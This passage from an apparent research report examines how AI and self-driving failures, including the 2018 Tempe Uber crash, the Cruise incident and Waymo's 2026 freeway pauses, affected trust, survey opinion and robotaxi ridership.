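These studies didn't measure whether people delegated less after a failure than they otherwise would have. Two recent experiments come closer, although the AI in them answered questions or drew diagrams and could not act on its own.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment with a simulated AI that was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about images. Participants did the three tasks in random order, with ten questions in each. For each question, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

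Participants updated their beliefs at about half the Bayesian rate. For example, suppose someone expects an AI to be right 80% of the time and gives that belief the same weight as ten past results. One failure should lower the estimate to 73%, but at the average rate in the experiment it would fall only to about 76%. A user who updates this slowly will keep using a bad system too long and take too long to return to one that has improved.

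Some of the carry-over between tasks (3 to 4 points for every 10) could reflect participants' general optimism, since starting estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. But when the researchers left participants' stated beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate, which suggests that participants' experience with the AI carried over too.

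The researchers also estimated how beliefs affected delegation. With belief in the AI and confidence in oneself both measured from 0 to 1, and leaving out adjustments for the task and question, their model is

log-odds of delegating = constant + 1.92 × belief − 1.54 × self-confidence

If a run of failures lowers a person's belief in the AI by 30 points, the model predicts that someone who used to delegate half the time will delegate about 36% of the time on the same task. On the next task, it predicts that their belief will start about 9 to 13 points lower than it otherwise would and that they will delegate about 45% of the time. Failures on one task therefore seem to reduce delegation on the next, but much less than on the same task. These estimates come from small online tasks with a bonus of at most £3, so they are a rough guide to decisions about email or money.

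Pochampally and colleagues suggest that beliefs about an agent's competence carry over between tasks, while the wish for control depends on the task. The students' quick return to trusting OpenClaw seems to conflict with this carry-over, but they hadn't seen the agent fail at writing, so they had little reason to doubt its comparison of internships.

Bad results from one system may also reduce the use of others. The paper on belief updating cites research by Richardson and colleagues in which people used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use unrelated ones. The researchers called this a "one bad apple" effect.

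The other experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured willingness to delegate by how much people would pay to use an AI tool. First, 577 US adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

Participants bid an average of $0.27 for the chance to use the tool after seeing one error in ten, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A user who starts with no idea of the failure rate (the Beta(1,1) prior) would expect the tool to fail 17% of the time after one error and 50% after five. The chance to use it would then be worth about $0.42 after one error and $0.25 after five, a drop of $0.17, but actual bids dropped by $0.06. People who saw one error therefore bid about $0.15 below the tool's apparent value,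 while those who saw five bid about $0.04 below it.

The $0.06 drop looks like slow updating, but it could also reflect participants' doubts about their own instructions. They had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, and the reward depended on the result. If they expected those instructions to fail half the time, the values would be about $0.21 and $0.13, and the drop would be close to what the errors justified.

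The researchers had also expected errors on easy diagrams to do more damage than errors on hard ones, as in the earlier automation experiments. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. After five errors on easy diagrams, however, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid $0.09 less than people who followed the subject at least weekly. The researchers found this only in a later exploratory analysis, but it is what one would expect if newcomers judge an AI by human standards.

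## Surveys before and after early self-driving car crashes

In these experiments and user studies, people watched, recalled or imagined an AI failure, but most people learn about serious failures from the news. To measure how a news story changes opinion, researchers need to know what people thought before it was published, and they rarely have a survey running at the right time. One team was running a survey in March 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian.

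### A crash as a natural experiment

When a self-driving car crashes while a survey is running, chance largely determines whether someone answers the day before or the day after, much as if an experimenter had assigned people to groups at random. The two groups should then be alike except that one has heard the news, so the difference between their average answers estimates the effect of the news. Researchers call this a natural experiment.

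Comparing surveys from before and after a crash can mislead if different kinds of people answer them. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018), from the federation of US motoring clubs, reports that 83% of women and 63% of men were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. If a survey's respondents were 60% men before a crash and 40% men after it, the share afraid would rise from 71% to 75% without anyone changing their mind. Researchers can adjust for sex or age, but not for traits they didn't record. For example, people alarmed by the crash may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about self-driving cars.

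Other news can also affect survey results. Five days after the pedestrian's death, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system crashed in California and killed its driver, so surveys from the following weeks mostly measure the effect of both crashes.

Changes in a survey question can create a trend where there is none. In January 2017, AAA (2017) asked drivers how they would feel driving an ordinary car among self-driving ones, and 54% said they would feel less safe. In April 2018, 63% of adults told AAA that they would feel less safe near a self-driving car while walking or cycling. The 9-point difference may come from the change in question, since people on foot have more to fear from any car.

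### The Tempe crash and the survey already running

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car on a public road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Green writes in *Death By Uber 1* that the driver had completed 72 routine laps of the test circuit before the crash, and such routine can produce complacency.

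The Tempe police chief thought the crash was probably unavoidable, but experts who watched the car's videos blamed Uber's technology (Dawid, 2018, *Failure of Automated Driving Technology Blamed for First Pedestrian Fatality*). Prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not Uber.

Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues (2022, *Automated Vehicle Failure*) opened an online survey about two weeks before the crash on how pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users saw automated vehicles. By the time it closed on 30 April, six weeks after the crash, 1,409 US adults had answered. The survey measured general impression, trust, acceptance and perceived safety. All four showed statistically significant drops after the crash, though the drops were not necessarily large. General impression, trust and acceptance returned to their earlier levels after about a month, but perceived safety had not recovered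 when the survey closed.

Tapiro and colleagues accounted for respondents' age, gender, education, place of residence and usual means of transport, so the drops are less likely to have come from a change in who answered. The recovery is harder to establish. If responses arrived evenly, about 170 people answered each week, which gives each weekly percentage a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. Trust could have stayed several points lower without the researchers detecting it.

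If perceived safety really did take longer to recover, one reason may be that the crash gave people new information about safety. Someone's general impression of the technology can improve as the crash fades from the news, but they still know that one of these cars has killed a pedestrian. Tapiro and colleagues describe the drops as a first failure effect, but the survey can only show a reaction to the first such death, not whether a second would have mattered less.

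### Polls and tweets from the same weeks

Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) compares two polls of about 2,200 adults each, one from mid-January and one begun 11 days after Herzberg's death. The share who thought self-driving cars were safer than human drivers fell from 33% to 27%, and the share who thought they were less safe rose from 36% to 50%. Since "less safe" gained 14 points and "safer" lost only 6, much of the change probably came from people who had taken neither side in January.

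In the second poll, 60% of adults had heard at least something about the Uber crash and 40% about the Tesla one. If only people who had heard about the Uber crash changed their minds, the 14-point rise across all adults would mean a rise of about 23 points in that group.

AAA's telephone surveys show a similar change. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share of US drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% in December 2017, then rose to 73% in April 2018. Each survey has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true rise after the crash was probably between 4 and 16 points.

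Fear after the crash was higher than in December 2017 but no higher than in early 2017, because it had fallen more during 2017 than it rose afterwards. Among Millennials, the share afraid fell from 73% in January 2017 to 49% in December, then rose to 64% in April 2018. AAA singled them out as the generation that reacted most to the crashes, but their fear had also fallen the most the year before.

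The December survey may have measured an unusually low level of fear, in which case fear would have risen somewhat without a crash. Answers to another question are slight evidence of this. The share of drivers who wanted driver-assistance features in their next car fell from 59% to 51% between the two 2017 surveys, even though fear of self-driving cars was also falling (Fortune, 2018). But Morning Consult also found a large change from its own January 2018 baseline, so an odd December sample can't be the whole explanation.

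Twitter users reacted even more strongly. In *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021) classified the tone of over 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crashes. The negative share of tweets about self-driving or autonomous technology rose from 14% to 46%. For tweets about Uber, the negative share rose from 19% to 30%, and the positive share fell from 27% to 23%.

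These figures reflect what people were talking about as much as what they believed. A tweet that only reports that a car killed someone can count as negative, and people who had never tweeted about self-driving cars may have joined in. Suppose the crashes doubled the number of tweets, the original users' tweets stayed 14% negative, and 78% of the additional tweets were negative. The overall negative share would rise to 46% without any of the original users changing their opinion.

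People tweet about Uber for reasons unrelated to self-driving, such as a late taxi, and those tweets dilute any change after the crash. The larger change for the technology than for Uber is therefore weak evidence of failure transfer, in which people blame all self-driving cars for one company's crash. Asking people separately about Uber's self-driving cars and a competitor's would provide better evidence. Amitai Bin-Nun of Securing America's Future Energy, a group that supports self-driving cars, told Morning Consult that the public often lumps all such vehicles together. Bin-Nun worried that people would link the Uber test car with Tesla's Autopilot, which requires the driver to supervise it.

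Another method is to ask people whether a crash changed their mind. BikePGH, a cycling charity, did this in 2019 in Pittsburgh, where Uber also tested its cars. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha (2023), in *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*, analysed 726 complete responses. Of these respondents, 263 (36%) said Herzberg's death had made them more negative about sharing the road with self-driving cars, 21 (3%) said it had made them more positive, and 442 (61%) reported no change.

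People are not very good at remembering what they used to think, and respondents who already disliked the cars may have used the question to say so. Of those who said they had become more negative, 20% fully approved of testing on Pittsburgh's streets, compared with 65% of those who said their opinion hadn't changed. The crash may have caused this gap, or the gap may have existed already. The two groups were about equally likely to have cycled near a self-driving car (54% and 55%).

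### Why the 2016 Tesla crash changed less

The 2018 crashes followed a fatal one in 2016. On 7 May that year, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry turning left across its path, and the Tesla's driver died. Planetizen's *#TeslaCrash* notes that neither the driver nor Autopilot braked. The crash became public on 30 June.

Fortune reported on two surveys from that July. AlixPartners, a consulting firm, surveyed more than 1,500 Americans and found that interest in self-driving cars dropped by about 3 points in six weeks, while awareness rose by about 10 points, to 81–85%. A 3-point drop between samples of that size could be chance. Boston Consulting Group surveyed people in the United States, Germany and China and found no significant change since the previous year. In the US, 48% were willing to try a fully self-driving car, slightly fewer than before.

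AAA's figures barely moved either. Before the crash, 75% of U.S. drivers were afraid of self-driving cars (Automotive Fleet, *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars*, 2016), and in the next survey, in January 2017, 78% were. But that survey took place six months after the news, so it would have missed a rise in fear that lasted only a month. Fear also had less room to grow because three quarters of drivers were already afraid.

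The reaction may have been stronger in 2018 partly because the victim was a bystander. People can avoid the risks of Autopilot by not using it, but they can't keep other people's self-driving cars off the streets they share. This explains worry about walking near the cars better than fear of riding in them, yet both were high in April 2018.

The two systems also differed in purpose. Tesla sold Autopilot as an aid for a driver who was supposed to keep watching, so its failure was weaker evidence about cars that drive themselves. Uber was testing a car designed to drive itself, and that technology had been used very little on the road. Within days of Herzberg's death, Stanford CIS (2018), a centre for the study of law and technology, noted that the United States has about one road death per 100 million miles and that automated vehicles had driven nowhere near that far.

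Uber's test cars had covered a little over two million miles, according to Government Technology. At the ordinary American death rate, the chance of at least one death over that distance is about 2%. If the cars were ten times as dangerous, it would be about 18%. After the fatal crash, someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should have been about 90% sure that Uber's cars were the more dangerous kind. A large drop in trust in Uber's cars was therefore not obviously an overreaction, though someone judging all self-driving cars should also have counted the miles that other companies had driven without killing anyone. By contrast, a single failure by an agent that carries out millions of tasks a day is almost no evidence about its failure rate.

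Because the technology was so new, the crash may also have had high signal value, making people expect worse to come.

The Uber crash probably also drew more attention. The public learned of it at once and could watch video from the car, whereas the 2016 Tesla crash became known only after nearly eight weeks. Morning Consult's poll allows a closer comparison, because the Uber crash and another Tesla crash both happened in March 2018. Fewer people had heard about the Tesla crash, even though it was more recent. But the poll doesn't show whether the Uber crash attracted coverage because of the bystander, the type of car or the novelty of the event.

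Some of the difference between 2016 and 2018 may also come from the surveys asking different questions. AlixPartners asked about interest, AAA about fear, and Morning Consult about safety compared with human drivers. Someone who becomes more afraid of self-driving cars can still be interested in them.

### The AAA series after 2018

AAA repeated its telephone survey in January 2019, ten months after Herzberg's death. AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) reports that 71% of respondents were afraid and concludes that attitudes "have not rebounded". Tapiro and colleagues, by contrast, had found that trust recovered within about a month, although perceived safety did not recover in their survey. The two results are compatible if fear of riding behaves more like perceived safety than like trust. Alternatively, AAA may have judged the rebound against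 a December 2017 figure that was unusually low.

In 2020, AAA moved from telephone interviews to a panel whose members mostly answered online, and *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warns that the results are not directly comparable with those of earlier years. The share of people who were unsure rose from 7% in April 2018 to 28% in 2020, perhaps because people choose "unsure" more readily on a screen than when speaking to an interviewer.

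| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | What had changed since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | |
| January 2017 | 78% | Tesla driver's death reported, June 2016 |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber and Tesla deaths, March 2018 |
| January 2019 | 71% | |
| January 2020 | about 60% | New survey method |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise robotaxi crash, October 2023 |
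| January 2025 | 61% | |

The 2020 figure is 60%, the share left after subtracting the 12% who would trust the car and the 28% who were unsure. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports the rise in 2023, and FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports the fall to 61%.

The 12-point fall in fear since April 2018 shown in the table is weak evidence that people have got over the crash, because many more people now say they are unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, 80% were afraid in January 2017, before the crash, 78% in April 2018 and 82% in January 2025. Leaving out the unsure removes most of the apparent improvement, but it doesn't fully correct for the new survey method, since people who are unsure on a screen might have leaned towards fear on the telephone.

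The effect of Herzberg's death in 2018 can be traced in AAA's figures only until January 2019, and the figures have since moved just as much for other reasons. Fear rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, before the Cruise crash, which was a larger rise than the one after Herzberg's death. The later fall from 66% to 61% could be chance, given the 4.4-point margin of error that Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports for 2025.

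The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety runs a separate annual survey, which began asking its current questions in 2019. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers' trust in fully self-driving cars declined, as did their comfort with robotaxis, so the survey shows no sign that opinion was recovering from the 2018 crashes. Trust in systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision rose over the same period. The foundation suspects that media coverage of robotaxi crashes and traffic violations contributed to the decline, but its survey didn't test this.

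The foundation had answers from the same 316 drivers in 2019–2020 and 2024–2025, so changes in the results were not caused by different people answering. It asked how much automation they would be most comfortable with in a car of their own. The share choosing a car that drives itself completely, either everywhere or in some conditions, fell from 34% to about 25%. Drivers who started at either extreme tended to move towards the middle, which would happen if some answers were partly random, but randomness alone probably wouldn't lower the share that much. These drivers were not a representative sample.

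More recent polls use different questions. In February 2026, 71% of US adults said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, according to the Pew Research Center (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). AAA's 2019 figure was also 71%, but someone who is "not too comfortable" may not be afraid. UT Austin surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026 and found that about one in four would be comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car.

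### Opinions about a car almost nobody could use

Almost none of the people surveyed in 2016 and 2018 could have ridden in a driverless car. Insurance Journal reported that even by early 2019, Waymo's new robotaxi service in suburban Phoenix had only hundreds of customers. Whether or not Herzberg's death made respondents afraid to ride, almost none could act on their views, so the surveys measured attitudes, and at most intentions, rather than changes in actual delegation.

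Some respondents may not have had a clear idea of the product either. In a SurveyUSA poll described in Butler Eagle's *Americans still don't trust self-driving cars, poll shows*, 48% of 1,200 adults said they would never get into a self-driving taxi. A fifth wrongly believed that people could already own a completely driverless car. Answers about an imagined product have no consequences for the people giving them, and they may change once someone has to choose between a robotaxi and a long wait.

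The crash reduced the use of self-driving cars because Uber stopped its tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Public opinion may have influenced these decisions, so attitudes can matter even when people have nothing to delegate. But the size of a drop in a poll is not a direct estimate of how many customers a working service would lose.

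Pew's 2026 survey suggests that people who have ridden in driverless cars may answer very differently from those who haven't. Only 5% of adults had ridden in one. Of these, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Riding may have reassured them, but people who were already comfortable were also more likely to take a ride.

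## Opinion and ridership in cities with robotaxis

People in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix can hire driverless taxis. Residents polled there see these cars on their own streets, and ride counts show how often people let the cars drive them, so researchers can compare what people think of robotaxis with what they do.

### The Cruise crash

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission gave Cruise, backed by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Alphabet, unlimited access to San Francisco's streets for driverless taxis. The city's fire chief had told the commission that the cars weren't ready, and cited 34 incidents.

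That October, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman downtown, and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged her 20 feet. According to The Frisc, a local news site, regulators finally acted because Cruise failed to give them the full video. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, ending the company's 16-month run in the city. Cruise reported no trips in November (Our World in Data, 2026). The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, and the woman received a settlement of more than $8 million.

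The withheld video was a second reason to distrust Cruise. Outsiders have to judge a robotaxi company largely by what it reports, and a company that withholds one video may also have withheld information about other failures. It could therefore have been reasonable for trust to fall further than the crash alone would justify.

Cruise's customers could no longer ride, so its ride counts can't show how they reacted. Waymo ran a similar service in the same city, so its counts give some evidence of whether Cruise's failure put people off other robotaxis. Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, puts Waymo's trips at under 1 million in 2023 and 4 million in 2024. The growth didn't start immediately. According to Our World in Data, passengers in California's driverless taxis travelled less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024. Some customers may have been wary, but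 a shortage of cars may also have limited ridership, since Waymo had only about 200 on the street on a given day.

By August 2024, Waymo was providing 100,000 paid rides a week, double the figure of a few months earlier (Mathews, 2024, *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership*). Any riders the Cruise crash put off Waymo were too few to prevent this growth. The crash could still have put off more people than it appears, because some of Cruise's former customers probably switched to Waymo and made up for others who stayed away.

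### San Francisco's polls

GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports two polls of San Francisco voters. GrowSF is an advocacy group that favours driverless cars. In September 2023, 44% supported letting driverless vehicles carry passengers in the city and 51% opposed it. By July 2025, 67% supported it and 29% opposed it. Strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%.

The first poll took place before the Cruise crash, so the two polls can't isolate its effect. Support may have dropped in October 2023 and then recovered, or the crash may hardly have changed it. Either way, the polls show that support rose a lot over the next two years, despite a serious crash in the city and the cover-up that followed.

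Support may also have been unusually low in September 2023. The city's transport agency counted 200 incidents of odd robotaxi behaviour in August, the peak for that year, and 10 in November, after Cruise left. Voters in 2025 were judging a different set of cars, so some of the rise in support may be a correct response to better service.

A San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, republished by Mass Transit, found in May 2026 that 42% considered self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. The 42% isn't directly comparable with GrowSF's 67%, because GrowSF didn't offer a "mixed" answer. Among voters who took a side, 70% favoured the cars in both polls. This comparison is rough, since the "mixed" answer may have drawn more voters from one side than the other, but it suggests that no large, lasting loss of support followed the power cut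 of December 2025, when many residents saw Waymo's cars block junctions.

### Waymo's ridership and its incidents

Waymo occasionally announces how many paid rides it gives nationwide, and California publishes monthly totals for the state. The table shows California's totals as weekly averages.

| Date | Rides a week, US | Rides a week, California | Publicised incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | | 33,000 | |
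| August 2024 | 100,000 | | |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | | |
| May 2025 | | 198,000 | |
| September 2025 | | 233,000 | |
| December 2025 | 450,000 | | San Francisco power cut |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | | |
| Spring 2026 | | 330,000 (April) | Recall after floodwater swept a car into a creek; first freeway pause, from May |
| June 2026 | | 315,000 | Freeway pause continues |
| July–August 2026 | | 288,000 | Freeway service resumes gradually from late July |
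| September 2026 | | 357,000 | |
| November 2026 | over 500,000 | | Second freeway pause |

The national figures after 2024 come from InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* and from Sacra, an investment research firm. The California figures come from CleanTechnica's *Waymo at Nearly 1 Million Paid Trips a Month in California* (2025), Donnelly's *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California*, and Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

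Growth in California's monthly rides slowed from about 182% in the year to September 2025 to 50% in the year to September 2026. The absolute increase also shrank, from roughly 650,000 extra rides a month to a little over 500,000. But it is hard to attribute the slowdown to any one incident.

Hundreds of Waymo's cars got stuck at intersections when the power cut knocked out the traffic lights, according to Mass Transit. *Advancements in self driving cars* argues that reports overstated the problem. It says that the cars treated dark intersections as four-way stops, as California law requires, although some came to a halt, and that Waymo then suspended the service to avoid slowing traffic.

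Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows that ride requests in California rose by 40% in the last quarter of 2025, but most of that quarter came before the power cut. Growth in the state then slowed in the first quarter of 2026. The power cut may have put people off, or Waymo may already have reached most of the people in its service area who wanted it. National ridership kept rising, but Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February, and new customers there could have hidden losses in San Francisco.

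In the second incident, a Waymo car in San Antonio drove onto a flooded lane and ended up in a creek, and the company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles. Weekly rides in California fell in May and June and were lower still in July and August. The low point came months after the recall. If the recall had frightened customers, rides should have fallen most steeply right afterwards and recovered as the story faded.

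A more likely cause is that the service got worse. In May, after its cars drove into construction zones, Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide, which made many longer trips slower. Rides rose about 24% in September, once freeway access had largely returned. The pause doesn't explain why July and August were weaker than June, so the season may have played a part.

Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reports that a delayed regulatory decision also kept Waymo out of new parts of the state and prevented it from charging for rides in its newest vehicle. Huneycutt (2026), a manager at the utilities commission, issued the decision on 14 August. Slow growth in Waymo's paid rides before then could have resulted from these restrictions, even if no one had become less willing to use it.

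Waymo's fleet kept growing. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its mileage in California rose by 18% while rides fell by 3%, which meant about 18% fewer rides per mile. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41% to 48%. As Hubbard notes, this could mean that the fleet had outgrown demand, that Waymo was preparing to enter new areas, or that its cars were badly placed while freeway service was returning. Demand may have weakened, but the third-quarter figures can't establish that it did, or that fear of accidents was the cause.

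Fast growth can also hide a loss of customers. Nationally, Waymo's rides grew by about 5% a month between April 2025 and February 2026. If an incident during that period had permanently driven away one customer in 20, total rides would have stayed flat for one month (1.05 × 0.95 ≈ 1) and then started growing again. Researchers would need to follow individual customers to detect a loss of that size. They could start by counting how many people who rode in the month before an incident rode again in the month after.

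It is too early to judge the effect of the November 2026 freeway pause. Waymo said that month that it was still providing over half a million rides a week, the same phrase it has used since March. According to the forecasting service FutureSearch (2026), the company also filed recalls covering 4,488 vehicles on 19 and 20 November and stopped its Bay Area service for two days because of storms. If ridership turns out to have fallen at the end of 2026, fear will be only one of several possible causes.

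### Worse impressions, more interest

YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026), published in October, reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during the year while their willingness to consider using it rose. This is close to a direct test of whether opinion and delegation move together.

One explanation is that people everywhere hear the bad news, while Waymo's expansion gave more of them a practical reason to consider a ride. The two changes may also have occurred in different people. Someone in a city without robotaxis can come to think worse of Waymo without giving up any rides, while people who live where it has just opened may start comparing its prices with Uber's.

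People can also want a robotaxi for reasons unrelated to safety. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 US adult citizens, only 17% named fewer accidents as an advantage of a driverless taxi over one with a human driver. More named not having to tip (45%), availability at all hours (40%) or not having to talk to anyone (34%). Asked which was safer to ride in, 65% chose a car driven by an average person and 7% a driverless car. Yet 32% were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars, up from 25% in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), a poll from the previous September. The December power cut happened between the two polls, so it evidently didn't reduce national enthusiasm for long.

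Los Angeles County has had robotaxis for less time than San Francisco. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) surveyed 1,280 residents between February and May. In the previous year, 5% had used a driverless taxi and 28% had used a service with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft. Only 9% considered driverless vehicles safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport, but the figures for Uber and Lyft (12%) and private cars (27%) were also low. The difference between driverless vehicles and Uber and Lyft could be due to chance.

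The order was reversed for safety from harassment and crime, with 23% of residents considering driverless vehicles safe, second only to private cars, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Women accounted for nearly all of the difference, with 21% considering driverless vehicles safe and 13% considering Uber and Lyft safe. A woman who thinks a robotaxi is slightly more likely to crash could therefore sensibly choose it over a stranger's car late at night. Questions about trust in the technology don't capture this choice because they leave out how the person would otherwise travel.

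Trust also depends on what the car is carrying. J.D. Power, a market research firm, found in 2026 that 54% of consumers had high trust in self-driving vehicles to pick up food, while 31% had high trust in them to transport children.

People with little chance to ride are mostly wary. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, found Britons the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. In an earlier YouGov poll, 85% of Britons said they would choose a taxi with a human driver if cost and convenience were equal. But in another YouGov poll, 78% of Americans also chose the human driver, even though some of them live in cities with robotaxis. In practice cost and convenience are rarely equal, and neither poll shows how much cheaper or quicker a robotaxi would have to be to change people's minds.

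### Reassurance or self-selection

The gap in comfort between riders and non-riders that Bishop reported for Pew also appears in the UT Austin survey. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala (2026) found that 72% of past riders in the survey would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Wariness should fade as robotaxis spread if riding causes most of this gap, but it may not if the people who ride were already comfortable.

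Self-selection could explain the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. About 7% of adults in the survey had ridden. If riding changed nobody's mind, comfortable adults would have been roughly eight times as likely to ride as the rest (about 20% compared with about 2.6%). That is quite plausible, because people rarely pay for something that frightens them. Other groups differed by similar amounts. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 and over, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college or an associate degree.

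People who took up Waymo also used ride-hailing more often. YipitData (2026), which analyses receipts, compared 268 of them with 9,493 Uber customers in the same areas who never took up Waymo. In the first half of 2025, those who took up Waymo averaged 22.8 trips across ride-hailing services, compared with 12.9 for the others. Someone who takes a taxi every week has more reason and more chances to try a new kind.

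San Francisco's polls are better evidence that exposure reassures people, because they included voters who had ridden and voters who hadn't, so self-selection into riding can't explain a citywide rise in support. National opinion changed much less over roughly the same period, with fear of riding falling by only 7 points in AAA's surveys. The polls asked different questions, but the contrast suggests that something local helped change minds in San Francisco.

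Riding may not have been the cause. Residents also saw the cars pass safely every day, heard from friends who used them, and lived through Cruise's departure. San Francisco may be unusually receptive, too. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 31% of Americans supported allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town. In San Francisco, support was already 44% in September 2023, after a summer of complaints about the cars.

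Most people don't try robotaxis where they are available. In the same poll, 19% of respondents believed that driverless taxis operated in their city, and only about one in six of those had taken one. Riding may reassure people, but the most frightened are the least likely to ride. To measure the effect of riding properly, a researcher could give free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and then survey all of them, though this would still leave out people too frightened to volunteer.

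Riding in a robotaxi doesn't seem to change some attitudes. Batur and Pendyala found that about three quarters of respondents wanted a way to take manual control if something went wrong, and that riders were as likely to want this as non-riders. People can therefore be comfortable delegating and still want to be able to intervene, like the students who trusted an agent with their email but wanted it to ask before sending.

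### When regulators withdraw permission

People who lose trust in robotaxis can book a different ride, but a regulator can remove the option for everyone, including passengers who would have kept riding. One DMV decision brought Cruise's rides to zero, regardless of what its customers thought.

The DMV acted again in November 2026, this time against Waymo. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the company's cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame on 5 November. In a separate incident, another car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the company from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto,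 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so the California decision also affected passengers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. That was partly luck, since people could have been working in the construction zones. The company had made changes after the similar incidents in May, but the DMV said Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones. A failure that recurs after an attempted fix is good evidence that the problem remains, so a stronger reaction the second time was reasonable, even though people often react most to the first failure.

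The ban was also narrower than the one on Cruise. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, where, going by the DMV's order, it had not shown this problem to the same degree, and it could test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This is similar to a user restricting what an agent may do while continuing to use it. When regulators can restrict only the function that failed, people can keep using the rest of the service.

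There is a good case for leaving some of these decisions to regulators. They can demand videos and incident reports that passengers never see, as the Cruise case shows. Robotaxis also put pedestrians and road workers at risk, who did not choose to delegate. But a ban does harm if it moves passengers into more dangerous cars, and regulators, like the public, may react to how dramatic an incident is.

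### Whether avoiding robotaxis is a mistake

People who avoid robotaxis because of a crash are under-delegating only if the cars are safe enough to be worth using. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. State data show that Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though its cars drove further. The third-quarter rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles, which includes any contact, however minor, was the lowest in the seven quarters of data.

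Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Frisc in 2024 that federal estimates of death rates rest on at least 300 million miles of driving, while Waymo and Cruise had each covered about 5 million by the spring of 2023. Waymo has since driven about 270 million miles, so this objection is much weaker now, but it still partly applies to deaths. At the US rate of about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause around three deaths over that distance, too few for a precise comparison. Injuries are far more common, so the evidence on them is stronger.

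Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its past miles may be a poor guide to how today's cars drive. The record could make the current cars look worse or better than they are. This matters most for freeways, where Waymo began offering rides in California only in November 2025. The cars could have a good average record across all roads and still have a serious weakness in construction zones, and a passenger can reasonably trust the car in town but not on a freeway.

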